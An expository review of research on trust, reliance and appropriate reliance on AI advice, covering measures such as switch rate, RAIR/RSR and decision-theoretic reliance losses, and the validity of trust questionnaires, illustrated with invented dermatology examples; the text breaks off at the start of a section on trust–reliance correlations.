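# Trust and Appropriate Reliance: What Questionnaires Can and Cannot Show About AI Explanations and Team Performance

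## What do trust, reliance and appropriate reliance mean?

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to their users. Much of the field deals with situations in which an AI system recommends an answer to a person making a decision, along with an explanation that gives some account of why the system produced it. To find out whether such explanations help, researchers show them to people and collect two kinds of data. Questionnaires record whether people trust, like or understand the system, and logs of their decisions record what they did with its advice and how often their final decisions were correct.

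A dermatologist looking at a magnified image of a dark spot has to decide whether it is a melanoma, the cancer that causes most skin-cancer deaths, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that diagnoses such images and explains its diagnoses in dermatological terms. With this system, dermatologists reported more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the AI than with a conventional system that gives no explanations.

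The dermatologists' higher trust in the system matters to hospital staff who are unsure whether anyone will use it, but it does not show that the dermatologists took its advice more often or missed fewer melanomas. A dermatologist could report more trust and still make the same diagnoses. She could also trust the system more, defer to it more and do worse, if she deferred more on images that the system got wrong. Chanda and colleagues also set out to assess diagnostic accuracy, as a separate outcome.

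### Attitude, behaviour and outcome

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The dermatologist is uncertain because early melanomas look like other skin tumours, and vulnerable because she is responsible for the diagnosis. Her trust is her expectation that the system will help her make the right diagnosis. Researchers usually ask about trust in a questionnaire.

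Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. If the system answers "melanoma" and she adopts that answer, she has relied on the system, regardless of what she thinks of it or whether the answer is correct.

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, as when the system classifies a melanoma as a nevus (a benign mole) and the clinician sends the patient home. Underreliance means rejecting right advice, as when the system correctly flags a melanoma and the clinician overrules it. Either error can lead to a missed cancer, so the number of missed cancers alone can't distinguish them. Appropriate reliance, in its simplest definition, means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do this deliberately, the clinician needs discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong for each image.

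Team performance is the quality of the final diagnoses she makes with the system's advice. In an invented example, she gets 75 out of 100 images right alone and the system gets 90 right alone. If she gets 85 right with its advice, the team does better than she does alone but worse than the system. If she gets 93 right, the team does better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. She can't achieve this by following every piece of advice, since that yields exactly 90. In a two-way choice like this one, she has to overrule more wrong answers than right ones.

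The same example shows why the word "appropriate" is hard to apply. Suppose the dermatologist doesn't know which ten of the system's answers are wrong. Her best policy is then to follow all of them, which raises her number of correct answers from 75 to 90. She has overrelied ten times if we judge by outcomes, though there was nothing wrong with her strategy. Lee and See leave room for judging by strategy when they write that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be incorrect. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* also looks at how the person chose. It traces bad choices about automation to three errors, none of which she makes by following all 100 answers: failing to notice that there is an alternative, misjudging what the alternatives are worth, and knowingly taking the one with the lowest expected outcome.

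Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, take the opposite view. They regard a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system as merely complying, and they favour a definition by Schemmer and colleagues that requires people to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and act on the difference. The 22 experiments they reviewed also use different definitions. Ten measure only whether the final decision followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Another ten measure whether people corrected or kept their own first answer when the system disagreed, and two measure whether the system's influence helped or harmed. The strategy view seems fairer for judging a user who has little evidence about whether the advice is correct, but discrimination is the better standard for judging an explanation, because an explanation given with each piece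 of advice should provide some of that evidence.

### Misuse, disuse and the place of trust

These ideas predate explainable AI and come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with it, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation.

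They observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the danger was. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 spots, ten are melanomas. An alarm catches all ten but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990, so 99 of its 109 alarms are false. A dermatologist who learns to ignore it has a reason, even though she will eventually ignore a true alarm.

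Lee and See begin with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

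To explain such cases, Lee and See had to settle what trust is, because the literature they reviewed disagreed. Some writers defined it as an expectation. Others, including the most widely cited, defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. A few defined it as the resulting behaviour or state of risk. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. They placed trust at the attitude stage and reliance at the end, and wrote in a much-quoted line that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Defining trust as behaviour, they argued, would credit it with the effects of workload, awareness of the situation or self-confidence, all of which also change what people do.

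They also asked when trust is deserved. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in that capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or moments. A dermatologist has well-calibrated trust if she expects the system to be right nine times in ten and it is. But this doesn't help her find its mistakes unless her trust also rises and falls from image to image. A single rating of the system at the end of a study cannot show that variation.

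### Why the two come apart

People can rely on a system that they do not trust. A dermatologist with forty images to read before noon and no colleague to ask may accept the system's answers on the hard ones despite thinking poorly of it. Raees and Papangelis note that someone with little trust in a system may have to rely on it anyway, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about its source. People may also rely on a system because they doubt themselves. Lee and See report that operators with low confidence in their own control of a process were more inclined to hand over to the automatic controller.

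The hurried dermatologist is also a problem for definitions of reliance that include trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes overreliance as a behaviour and then describes it as the consequence of excessive trust. Excessive trust is only one of several causes. If she accepts a wrong answer because she has no time to check it, she has overrelied without trusting the system too much.

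People can also trust a system without relying on it, which tends to happen when they are confident in themselves. A dermatologist may trust the system but trust her own judgement more. Such confidence need not match ability. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people trusted themselves more than automation modelled on their own behaviour, although the two performed exactly alike. The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), who competed in teams with AI help, may show the same pattern. They failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. One of the strong teams underrelied and one of the weak teams overrelied, which could be explained by self-confidence, though two teams are weak evidence.

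Lack of time can also keep people from relying on automation they trust. A control room operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it may have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. But the advice is already on the dermatologist's screen, so haste makes her more likely to accept it.

Experiments have found that trust can differ when reliance does not, and the reverse. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In another, cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

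Researchers who use "trust" to mean both trust and reliance end up comparing different things. Scharowski and colleagues give two examples. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and reported that explanations increased "trust", which they measured as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and reported that explanations had no effect on "trust", which they measured with a survey scale. Both results could be true of the same people, because the first study measured reliance and the second measured trust.

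### Explanations and the claims made for them

Explanations come in a few main kinds. Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, usually with a heat map if the input is a skin image. Example-based explanations show similar earlier cases. Written rationales give reasons in words, for instance by naming a pattern that dermatologists already look for. Global explanations describe how the system works or performs overall. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* surveyed 26 papers on skin-cancer tools, of which 17 used image-based explanations and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

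All of them are meant to help people recognize a bad answer by the bad reason behind it. Image classifiers can learn to use irrelevant features that coincide with one diagnosis in the training data, such as a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark beside the spot. If the heat map for "melanoma" highlights the ruler, the dermatologist has grounds to discard the advice. Chanda and colleagues want explanations so that doctors can assess the machine's suggestions case by case. They are doubtful about heat maps, which show the decisive region but leave the doctor to guess what in it mattered.

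The claims that explanations raise trust, that they change reliance, and that they improve decisions are separate and require different evidence. To test the first, researchers can compare trust ratings from people who saw explanations and people who did not. To test the second, they must record how often each group followed the advice. To test the third, they must score final decisions against the correct answers and include a comparison group that got the same advice without explanations.

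For the dermatologists, evidence on the third claim came from a separate experiment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and explanations raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on nevi) by 2.8 percentage points over a standard AI system. The gain is modest, but it is in diagnosis, and the comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) lists a larger rise, from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, but this came with AI assistance that included explanations, so the advice alone may account for some or all of it.

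The second claim is easy to mistake for the third, even in a study that measures appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, the score will rise if people simply become more likely to accept any advice.

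More trust is not always desirable. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who worked with AI advice. Their abstract states that explanations increased trust, but the results they tallied were mixed. Four studies found an increase in trust-related attitudes, three found a decrease and three found no effect. In two of the three studies that found a decrease, the explanations accompanied wrong advice, which a patient would want the clinician to trust less. Of the 45 studies, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Five measured all three. For the other 40, any account of how trust led to reliance, and reliance to better or worse diagnoses, must take the evidence for at least one step from different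 clinicians, often doing a different task.

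## How can one tell from decisions whether reliance was appropriate?

In an invented experiment, three dermatologists each sort the same 100 images into melanomas and nevi, with advice from an AI system that is right about 80 of them. They write down their own answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. All three get the same 70 images right at first. The dermatologist and the AI system are both right in 58 cases, only the AI system is right in 22, only the dermatologist is right in 12, and neither is right in 8. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree in the 34 cases where exactly one of them is right. In the other 66, the advice matches the first answer, and all three dermatologists keep it.

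The dermatologists differ in how they handle the 34 disagreements, of which the system is right in 22 and the dermatologist in 12. Dermatologist A switches to the system's advice 17 times, correcting 11 wrong answers and giving up 6 right ones. B switches 28 times, correcting 18 and giving up 10. C switches 17 times, correcting 16 and giving up one. A ends with 75 right answers, B with 78 and C with 85. A good measure of appropriate reliance should put C well ahead of the other two, but several common measures don't.

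### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice, is 83% for A and C and 94% for B. Most of this agreement is not evidence of reliance, because 66% of the answers already matched the advice before the dermatologists saw it.

The switch rate, which leaves those cases out, is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer. It is 50% for A and C and 82% for B. Researchers can calculate it only if they have recorded the person's first answer. They also don't all divide by the same number. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch rate as the percentage of decisions that users change after seeing the advice, and if that means all 100 decisions, A's rate falls from 50% to 17%.

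Eight of the 22 experiments in their review report agreement rates and eight report switch rates. Neither rate depends on whether the advice was right, so A and C look identical on both. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which 234 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with AI advice. To teach people when to rely on the system, the researchers first gave some participants eight practice reviews, four of which came with wrong advice. These participants judged whether the advice was right, corrected the words that the system had highlighted as its reasons, and got feedback on what they had missed. Afterwards they relied on the system less, but not more appropriately. If the researchers had looked only at switching, they could have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed overreliance.

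When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between the two:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a dermatologist first puts the chance of melanoma at 40%, the system says 80% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The measure captures partial movement, which a yes-or-no answer can hide. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change in the final estimate changes it a lot. Like the switch rate, it doesn't take into account whether the advice was right. If the spot is a nevus, she moved in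 the wrong direction, but the weight is still 0.25.

### Counting the two kinds of error

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, researchers have to know the right answers. They can then calculate an overreliance rate, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and an underreliance rate, the share of right advice that people reject. Both rates require only the advice, the final answer and the right answer, so researchers can calculate them even if people see the advice from the start.

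These rates do separate A from C. A accepts 14 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice (70%) and rejects 11 of the 80 right ones (14%). C accepts 9 of the wrong ones (45%) and rejects 6 of the right ones (7.5%), so she does better on both. B accepts 90% of the wrong advice and rejects 5% of the right advice.

It is important to report both overreliance and underreliance, because a fall in overreliance alone could just mean that people had become more reluctant to accept any advice. Raees and Papangelis counted 13 experiments that reported overreliance and only eight that reported underreliance, so at least five reported overreliance without underreliance.

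The overreliance rate also includes mistakes that the advice did not cause. In eight of the 100 cases, the dermatologist and the system independently make the same mistake. These cases count as accepted wrong advice, so a dermatologist who never looked at the advice would have an overreliance rate of 40%. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object to the usual rates because, when a final answer matches the advice, they do not show whether the person judged the advice to be good or already had the same idea. They add that it matters ethically whether an AI system's advice led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or she would have got it wrong anyway.

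### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Their remedy is to use the first answer and to look only at cases where the advice contradicts it. They define two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that they keep against wrong advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

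$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

For A, RAIR is 11/22 and RSR is 6/12, so both are 50%. For B they are 82% and 17%, and for C 73% and 92%. Someone who always took right advice and never took wrong advice would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this in practice, because some of an AI system's errors are random and a person has no way to recognize them.

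Every case in a two-step experiment falls into one of eight combinations, depending on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe how three schools of thought label these combinations. The traditional view compares the final answer with the advice. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view, from work by Cabitza and colleagues, concerns whether the technology's influence helps or harms people's decisions.

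| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
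| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

The labels can mislead readers who compare studies. In the dominance view, a dermatologist who corrects her mistake after correct AI advice shows "beneficial overreliance", but in the traditional view overreliance is always an error. A reported increase in overreliance could therefore be good or bad, depending on which view the study uses.

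Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four combinations in which the advice confirms the first answer. If all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on herself. If she abandons an answer that the system shares, she has relied on neither. The exclusion makes sense for measuring how people resolve disagreements, but it misses some of the influence advice can have. A dermatologist who was about to take a second look at a doubtful spot may decide not to once the system agrees with her. If both were wrong, the advice has led her to miss a chance to catch the mistake, and neither RAIR nor RSR will reflect this.

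The two ratios also miss some disagreements when there are more than two possible answers. In a multiple-choice test, a person may answer B and be advised C when the right answer is A. This case counts in neither ratio, because RAIR requires right advice and RSR requires a right first answer. Five of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a measure that includes such cases, the accuracy of final answers when the person's first answer differed from the advice. Dermatologists A, B and C score 50%, 59% and 79% on this measure. Someone who always followed the system would score 65%, more than A or B.

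### How much of a gain comes from discrimination?

Since the dermatologists keep every answer that the system shares, the two ratios determine how many of their final answers are right:

$$\text{final correct} = 58 + 22 \cdot \text{RAIR} + 12 \cdot \text{RSR}$$

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 17 | 28 | 17 |
| Agreement rate | 83% | 94% | 83% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| RAIR | 50% | 82% | 73% |
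| RSR | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Final correct | 75 | 78 | 85 |

A and C rely on the system equally often, but their scores differ by ten points. B does better than A but worse than the system would alone, because he rejects correct advice four times and keeps a correct answer against wrong advice only twice.

It would be natural to think that B is somewhat better than A at telling right advice from wrong. To check this, suppose that someone switches in a fraction *q* of the disagreements without any idea of which advice is right, perhaps by rolling dice. She will correct a fraction *q* of the 22 and give up the same fraction of the 12. Her RAIR is *q* and her RSR is 1 − *q*, so her score is

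$$58 + 22q + 12(1 - q) = 70 + 10q.$$

Random switching at A's rate of 50% would give a score of 75, which is exactly what A scored. At B's rate of 82% it would give 78.2, slightly more than his 78, so his advantage over A comes entirely from switching more often. C scores ten points more than random switching would give. Any experiment that reports both RAIR and RSR allows a quick test. The two ratios add up to 100% if people switch equally often to right and wrong advice, and to more than 100% if they switch more readily to right advice. The sum is 100% for A, 98% for B and 164% for C.

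It also follows from the formula that a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation is good if the AI system is more accurate than its users. Any explanation that makes people switch to the system's answer more often will raise their accuracy, even if the explanation is meaningless. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this doubt about a group of studies in which people did better with explanations than without, but never better than the AI system alone. The system was much more accurate than the people in all of these studies, so the explanations may only have persuaded people to follow it blindly.

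If reliance is undiscriminating and the AI system is less accurate than the person, each extra switch lowers the expected score. With the numbers swapped, so that the person is right in 80 cases and the system in 70, the expected score is 80 − 10*q*. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes a similar point, that the same tendency to rely can help or hurt depending on the state of the advice. It treats RAIR and RSR as descriptions of how a person used the AI system, and argues that whether the task still got done well when the advice was bad should be measured separately.

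This may help explain an odd result in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice and estimated their own performance. People who overestimated themselves relied on the system too little. But people who underestimated themselves relied on it more appropriately and performed better than those who judged themselves accurately, and they got significantly worse on both measures when a tutorial corrected their self-estimates. If the system was better at the problems than they were, low self-confidence would have helped them simply by making them switch to its advice more often.

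### An experiment with both ratios

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, got advice on each from a simple text classifier, and could then revise the answer. One group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked the reviews so that its advice was right for exactly half of them.

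| | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Advice with highlights | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In the group without highlights, participants kept their right answers against wrong advice 72% of the time (the RSR), but they also kept their wrong answers against right advice 70% of the time. They were reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong, so Schemmer and colleagues seem mistaken in interpreting the RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

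With highlights, the sum rises to 108%. RAIR rose by nine points, which was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), while the small fall in RSR was not significant. The paper concludes that people had not simply begun to rely on the system more, because RSR would then have fallen significantly too. That argument is weak on its own, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a real fall. The accuracy figures are better evidence. Because the advice was right only half the time, following it more often without telling good advice from bad would have slightly lowered people's accuracy. After seeing the advice, the group without highlights lost 1.6 points of accuracy while the group with highlights gained 2.5, and the difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02). More switching alone is unlikely to have produced that gain, so the highlights probably helped people tell good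 advice from bad a little better. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that neither feature-based explanations, example-based explanations, nor both together improved any form of reliance over advice alone.

Schemmer and colleagues use the two ratios to measure a degree of appropriateness, and reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for complementary performance. Neither group achieved that, not even the one that saw highlights, because people's final accuracy was not significantly different from their accuracy without advice. Of the three dermatologists, only C would meet that standard.

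### Grading outcomes and grading strategies

People score badly on both the overreliance rate and RSR when they follow a system that is more accurate than they are but whose mistakes they can't recognize, even if following it is their best policy. A fourth dermatologist, D, followed the system every time because she couldn't recognize its mistakes, and she got 80 right. Her RSR is zero and her overreliance rate is 100%, both the worst possible scores. A, who in effect tossed a coin, has an RSR of 50%, though she made five more mistakes than D.

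Fok and Weld argue that "appropriate reliance" has come to mean too many things, and they propose calling the two standards "outcome-graded reliance" and "strategy-graded reliance". The strategy-graded standard takes account of what a person could know at the time, and D does well by it despite doing badly by outcomes.

The sensible strategy depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues use Talone's distinction between random errors, which follow no pattern, and systematic errors, which a person could learn to recognize. If all errors are random, the best strategy is to follow whichever party is better on average, as D does. If the system tends to be wrong on images that contain a ruler, D should notice the rulers instead of following the system every time.

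Grading strategies is difficult because researchers must work out what the person could have known. In the hotel-review experiment, participants had no figure for the classifier's accuracy and got feedback on only two training reviews, so it would be hard to say how often a sensible person should have followed its advice. Most researchers grade by outcomes, perhaps because this avoids the question.

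### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure the quality of a strategy. They begin with a contradiction that A's results illustrate. A scored 75 and would have scored 80 by always following the system, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But she accepted wrong advice 14 times and rejected right advice only 11 times, which by the usual definition suggests that she relied on it too much. According to Guo and colleagues, published experiments invite the same two conclusions because the usual definition doesn't separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

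They define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final answer matches the advice when the advice differs from the person's initial answer, which is the same as the switch rate. To find the appropriate level, they imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the advice, and knows how often the person and the system are right in similar cases. She picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The payoff can be the number of right answers, or it can count a missed melanoma as worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

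In the dermatology example, suppose that 18 of the 34 disagreements involve plain images, and the system is right in all of them. The other 16 involve images with a ruler or pen mark beside the spot, and the system is right in 4 of these and the dermatologist in 12. The rational decision-maker follows the advice on plain images, ignores it on marked ones, and gets 58 + 18 + 12 = 88 cases right. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the best score possible for someone who must always follow the same party, here the system's 80. The difference of 8 is the most that the person and the system can gain by combining their answers.

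The appropriate reliance level is that of the rational decision-maker, who follows the advice in 18 of the 34 disagreements, or 53%. By this standard B overrelies at 82%, while A and C underrely very slightly at 50%. The remaining step is to work out the best expected score each dermatologist could get with the same number of switches. A dermatologist who switches 17 times would do best to switch only on plain images, and would score 87. One who switches 28 times would have to make ten of the switches on marked images, and would score at best 83. Guo and colleagues call the gap between the benchmark and this best score the reliance loss, and the gap between this best score and the actual score the discrimination loss.

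| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Best expected score at the same reliance level | 87 | 83 | 87 |
| Actual score | 75 | 78 | 85 |
| Reliance loss | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 5 | 2 |

(Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the possible gain, here 8, so that they can compare different experiments.)

A relies on the system about as often as she should, but she loses 12 points because she relies on it for the wrong images. She would gain five points by following all of its advice, but she could gain 12 by learning to watch for rulers, without switching any more often.

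Measuring the losses in points also takes into account how serious each mistake was. If the person and the system were both guessing, every reliance level would do equally well, and there would be no reason to criticize anyone for being far from the ideal one. A simple count of overreliance treats following advice that was slightly less likely to be right than one's own answer the same as following advice that was almost certainly wrong.

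In this framework, an explanation can't raise the benchmark, because Guo and colleagues assume that it adds no information to the case and the advice, and the rational decision-maker already uses both perfectly. An explanation is useful only if it helps real people get closer to the benchmark.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, including Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, which had counted acceptance of the advice as "trust". The system was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker barely improved on the system's performance by taking participants' answers into account, so the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. The reanalysis found similar reliance losses for participants who saw a heat map and those who saw the system's accuracy, but the accuracy group had a smaller discrimination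 loss. This is a little surprising, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show which pieces of advice are wrong. It might help people decide when they are confident enough in their own answer to overrule the system.

In another study, Bansal and colleagues used an AI system that was about as accurate as the participants, who answered questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. The teams did better than people or the system alone, but explanations did not improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people overrely, because people with explanations did better when the system was right and worse when it was wrong. The reanalysis also found that participants relied on the system more than the rational decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss rather than a result of this overreliance. If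 that is right, explanations that only adjust people's overall trust in such a system would do little good, and designers should instead try to show users where it is likely to fail.

The last experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, shows that whether AI advice appears to help can depend on which form of answer is recorded. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. The probabilities from people with AI advice scored better than those from people without it, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same.

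The rational benchmark is difficult to estimate, which matters most for the result about Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Researchers need many cases of the same sort to know how often the system is right about them, but every text or image may be unique. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound by treating the experiment's data as complete. If each case is unique, the rational decision-maker then in effect knows which answer is right. For the dermatologists, this would resolve every disagreement correctly and raise the benchmark from 88 to 92. The method would then be measuring outcomes again, because it would count errors that nobody could have foreseen against the dermatologists. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and they report that it supports the same conclusions. But the size of the discrimination loss depends on how finely one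 groups the cases, and even the lower bound assumes a decision-maker who knows the success rate in every group, which participants in these experiments usually have no way to learn.

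## What do trust questionnaires measure, and do they predict reliance?

Measuring discrimination requires an experiment with known answers and a record of each decision, whereas a questionnaire takes a few minutes at the end of a session. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Whether the scores are informative about reliance depends on what the questions cover and how closely the answers match people's behaviour.

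### The common scales

In most trust questionnaires, people rate statements on a scale, for example from "not at all" to "extremely", and the trust score is their average rating. The most popular one in AI research is the Trust between People and Automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000). Seven of its 12 items express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as wariness of the system.

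Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, has sections on reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. One faith item is about whether users believe the system's advice even when they don't know for certain that it is correct. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire also covers how familiar users are with such systems, how readily they trust automation in general, and what they think of the developers. In 2018 Hoffman and colleagues proposed a short scale for explainable AI, which includes items on whether the system's outputs are predictable and whether users like making decisions with it.

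Many researchers write their own items instead, or ask a single question such as "How much do you trust this system?" A single question is quick, but there are no other items to check the answer against. Home-made scales usually appear in only one study, so readers can't compare their scores with those from other studies.

These instruments measure different things. A dermatologist could think a system dependable, dislike using it and know nothing about its developers. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a minority of studies define trust explicitly, so readers often can't tell which of these the researchers meant to measure. The items also belong to different stages in Lee and See's sequence from beliefs to behaviour. An item about the system's competence measures a belief, while an item about whether the user would act on its advice measures an intention.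 Intention items should correlate better with reliance, because people answering them are more or less predicting their own behaviour.

### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable if it measures consistently. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well the items agree with one another. In its simplest form it depends only on the number of items *k* and the average correlation *r̄* between any two of them:

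$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Seven items with an average correlation of .69 have an alpha of .94, which most researchers would call excellent. An alpha this high means that the items have something in common, but we can't tell from it what that is, because seven rewordings of "I like this system" would also get a high alpha.

A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with other measures of the same or a closely related attitude. It has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the questionnaire, in this case how often people follow advice. A trust scale can be reliable and correlate with other trust scales without predicting behaviour.

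More than half of publications adapt the wording of an established questionnaire, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, and few check that the adapted version still works. To test the Jian scale with the word "AI" in place of "system", they showed 1,485 people short videos of an automated vehicle and a chatbot. In the trustworthy versions, the vehicle drove safely through a city and the chatbot answered simple questions correctly. In the untrustworthy versions, the vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the chatbot claimed that the sky is brown. Each participant watched a trustworthy video of one AI and an untrustworthy video of the other, and filled in the scale after each.

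The scale's items were internally consistent, with an alpha of .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items. Trust scores also correlated at .85 with a separate scale of trust in the particular situation. People who saw the competent chatbot gave it an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7, while those who saw the incompetent one gave it 2.00.

The scale's assumed structure had less support. Jian and colleagues had found correlations of about −.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust items and average all 12. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only −.70, and a single-factor model fitted their data poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was .103, well above the usual threshold of .06. Scharowski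 and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

The paper acknowledges that the two factors may result from item wording, since the distrust items are the negatively worded ones and people sometimes misread or skim past negative items. But trust correlated at .41 with positive emotions and distrust at only −.17, which is some evidence that distrust is more than a lack of trust. An AI explanation that exposes a system's weaknesses might make users more wary of the system without making them think it less dependable, and averaging all the items into one score would hide that difference.

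The validation did not test whether the scale predicts reliance, because participants only watched videos and had no advice to accept or reject. The contrast between the videos was also extreme, so a scale that distinguishes a chatbot that can correctly state the colour of the sky from one that can't may be too coarse to detect the effect of adding a heat map to a diagnosis.

### Do people who trust more also rely more?

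Researchers usually express the link between trust and reliance as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if one measure predicts the other perfectly. Its square is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for.

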